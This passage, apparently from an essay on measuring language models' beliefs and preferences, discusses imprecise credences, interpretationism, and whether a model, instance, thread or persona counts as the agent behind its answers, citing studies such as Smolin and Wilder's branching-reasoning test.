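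Charity has a particular drawback for studying language models, because a researcher who wants to know whether a model is overconfident can't start by assuming that its credences match its evidence. It is also unclear which attitudes would be reasonable for a system whose history consists of training on an enormous amount of text written by people who disagree with each other.

### If several pairs still fit

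If some pairs remain after the observer has applied every constraint, the agent's own attitudes may be imprecise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* describes a theory that represents an agent's beliefs by a set of probability functions, like a committee whose members each have a precise opinion. The agent needn't be confused about what it thinks. The philosopher Isaac Levi, quoted in the encyclopedia's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*, says that declining to give a number may come from "a very clear and cool judgement" that the evidence doesn't warrant one.

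Elga's *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* defends the opposite view. Two bets show why imprecise credences can look irrational. One wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 otherwise, and the other wins $15 if it stays dry and loses $10 otherwise. An agent whose credence in rain ranges from 0.3 to 0.7 might refuse both, since each bet has an expected loss at some credence in that range. But taking both guarantees a profit of $5. An agent that maximizes expected winnings with a single credence in rain would always accept at least one, because the first is worth taking at any credence of 0.4 or more and the second at any credence of 0.6 or less.

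That is an argument about what credences ought to be like, so it doesn't show that a given language model's credences are precise. Imprecise credences should have some detectable effect on the model's choices. If a model with a precise credence of 0.4 is indifferent between a bet on rain and a 40% chance of the prize, raising the chance to 45% should make it prefer the chance to the bet. A model whose credence ranges from 0.3 to 0.5 would have no settled preference at 35%, 40% or 45%. If forced to choose, it would still pick something, but its picks might depend on the wording or order of the options throughout that range. However, a model with a precise credence and very noisy answers could look much the same.

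Imprecise attitudes are a poor explanation for differences that no choice would reveal. If the value of money can depend to any degree on whether the program has a bug, every credence in a bug strictly between 0 and 1 fits the model's bets. Treating that whole range as the model's opinion would mean that it had practically no opinion about the bug, even if it would bet at 20 to 1 that there was none.

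A better explanation for those cases is that the word "credence" is vague. According to Elliott, the usual view of tied interpretations, which goes back to Lewis, is that it is indeterminate which of them is true. We can still say whatever they all agree on. If the tied interpretations give credences in a bug from 0.4 to 0.5, it is true that the model's credence is at most 0.5, but neither true nor false that it is 0.4. The imprecision is in how we describe the model, much as a hill can have a definite shape but no exact point where it begins.

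Goldstein and Levinstein mention a more drastic version of this idea. Language models may differ so much from familiar minds that there is no determinate fact about how our concepts apply to them. In that case, researchers might do better to develop new concepts than to keep trying to measure credence.

Someone interested only in prediction could treat any credence-utility pair that fits the choices as a useful summary. The choice between 0.4 and 0.5 would then be a convention, like the assumption of state-independent utility, and would give an engineer no reason to use one number rather than the other as a forecast.

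### Interpretationism and ties

According to *interpretationism*, to have beliefs and desires is to be predictable in terms of them. Smolin and Wilder quote Goldstein and Lederman's 2025 version, on which a system has given beliefs and desires exactly when we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it has them and is rational.

If two interpretations both predict the model's bets well enough, this definition implies that the model has both sets of beliefs. But a model can't have a credence of both exactly 0.4 and exactly 0.5 in the same bug. An interpretationist could avoid the contradiction by requiring the best interpretation instead of a good enough one. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) explain in *Where is the Mind?* that Goldstein and Lederman's approach judges interpretations by their tractability and power as well as their accuracy. Tractability would favour the simpler description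 of the model, which gives it a credence of 0.5.

A realist would object that the simpler description might be false. Whether an interpretationist can make sense of that objection depends on the version of the view. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) distinguishes *constitutive* interpretationism, on which having a belief consists in being interpretable as having it, from a *non-constitutive* version, on which the two merely always go together. On the constitutive version, if two interpretations tie on every criterion, nothing further could make one of them right. The non-constitutive version allows that something else, perhaps inside the model, makes the belief real. But if that something favoured one of two tied interpretations, the model would be interpretable as having beliefs it lacks, which even the non-constitutive version rules out.

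Interpretationists also need to avoid attributing beliefs and desires to everything, since one could predict a thermostat's behaviour by saying that it wants the room to be warm. *AI Wellbeing* attributes to the philosopher Daniel Dennett and others the solution that a system has beliefs and desires only if attributing them explains its behaviour better than treating it as a physical object or an artifact does. GPT-3.5 might not meet this condition, despite its nearly perfect consistency in the budget tasks. If the model was just splitting its points in the ratio of the two numbers in the question, that rule explains its answers better than a taste for meat and tomatoes does.

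### Whether the pattern extends beyond the battery

So far, we have assumed that there is a fact about what the agent would choose if the observer asked. This assumption holds more clearly for a language model given an exact prompt than for a person, because the model's weights and settings determine the probability of every possible reply. But a preference for tea over coffee is supposed to cover countless prompts. If a model chooses tea 95% of the time with one wording and 30% with another, there may be no fact about whether it prefers tea, even though both percentages are definite facts about the model.

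Asking more questions can therefore reveal that a preference is less definite than it seemed. Whether it does depends on how orderly the model's answers are outside the battery. The strongest evidence of order comes from Smolin and Wilder's study, in which the most capable models answered new kinds of question predictably. But those questions were all isolated decisions about events that either happen or don't. There is weaker evidence of order in what models want, since their rankings of outcomes have changed with the setting they were deployed in.

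In *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Modig and colleagues study such changes. They fit utility functions to language models' choices, then test how the utilities respond when they reframe the problem, tell the model to adopt a persona, or alter its internal states. If a persona changes the fitted utilities, we can describe the result as the same agent wanting different things or as a different agent answering.

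### Which agent the answers belong to

When we fit one credence function and one utility function to a record of choices, we assume that a single agent made them all. This was obviously true of Bob, but Beckmann and Butlin describe several candidates for the agent in a language model.

The *model* is the abstract function that its architecture and weights define. It is the same in every conversation, but its behaviour varies so much with context that a single set of beliefs and desires may not predict it well. A *physical instance* is a piece of hardware running the model. It is an unpromising candidate because one conversation may run on servers in New York, Texas and California in turn, and one chip may handle many conversations at once. A *virtual instance* is the model as it runs in a single conversation, whatever hardware it uses. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*,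 Chalmers favours a *thread*, which follows the conversation even if a different model takes over partway through.

The remaining candidate is a *persona*, the character that the model adopts. Anthropic illustrates this with a story in which Linda asks David for a reference, not knowing that he wants the same job. To continue the story, a language model has to represent what Linda and David each believe and want, but their beliefs and desires need not be the model's own. The helpful assistant that answers a researcher's questions may be a character in a similar sense. Beckmann and Butlin consider two versions of this view. One combines the persona with the model, and the other combines it with the virtual instance.

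These distinctions affect a battery that starts a new conversation for each question, as the one for code review did.

| Candidate for the agent | Who gave the 1,240 answers |
|---|---|
| Model | One agent |
| Virtual instance or thread | 1,240 agents, with one answer each |
| Persona, combined with the model | One agent, if the same character answered throughout |
| Persona, combined with the virtual instance | 1,240 agents, with one answer each |

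Asking all the questions in one conversation would give a virtual instance a long record, but its earlier answers could then influence later ones. Even this might not produce a single agent. The philosopher Jonathan Birch argues that little more than the transcript connects one step of a conversation to the next, and that this is not enough to sustain a lasting mind. Beckmann and Butlin reply that a model also carries forward the results of its earlier processing. When Llama 3 70B reaches the 101st token of a text, it can draw on the previous 100 tokens through 64,000 separate channels.

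Pooling the answers of several agents can make exact credences look indeterminate. Suppose that one of a model's personas has a credence of 0.2 in rain, another has 0.8, and each answers in half of the conversations. Offered a choice between a bet on rain and a bet with any stated chance of winning between 20% and 80%, the model would choose the bet on rain half the time. An observer might conclude that the model's credence was extremely imprecise, although each persona's credence was exact. Asking several questions in each conversation would expose the mixture, because the answers within any one conversation would fit either 0.2 or 0.8.

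Smolin and Wilder ran a test that separates the model from the instance in a similar way. They asked Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 to reason about a question, such as how likely a player was to be the werewolf, without asking for a number. They sampled several pieces of reasoning for each question, branched each piece into several independent continuations, and asked each continuation for a probability. If credences belonged entirely to the model, the probabilities shouldn't depend on which piece of reasoning a continuation started from.

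Shared reasoning explained about half of the variation in the reported probabilities for a given case. For example, if the reports for one case had a standard deviation of 0.10, the typical report would vary between pieces of reasoning with a standard deviation of about 0.07, and reports that followed the same piece would vary by about as much. A model's reports and decisions generally predicted each other better when both came from the same piece of reasoning, but they usually retained some predictive accuracy when they came from different pieces.

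These results suggest that instances of a model start with similar credences and then diverge as they reason. They don't prove that each instance is a separate agent, because a person who thought about a case on five days might also reach five different conclusions. The figure of one half also covers only the variation within a case, so instances could still agree closely about which cases are more likely than others. The test also didn't vary the persona. A researcher could give the branches different characters to play and check whether the probabilities cluster by character as well as by reasoning.
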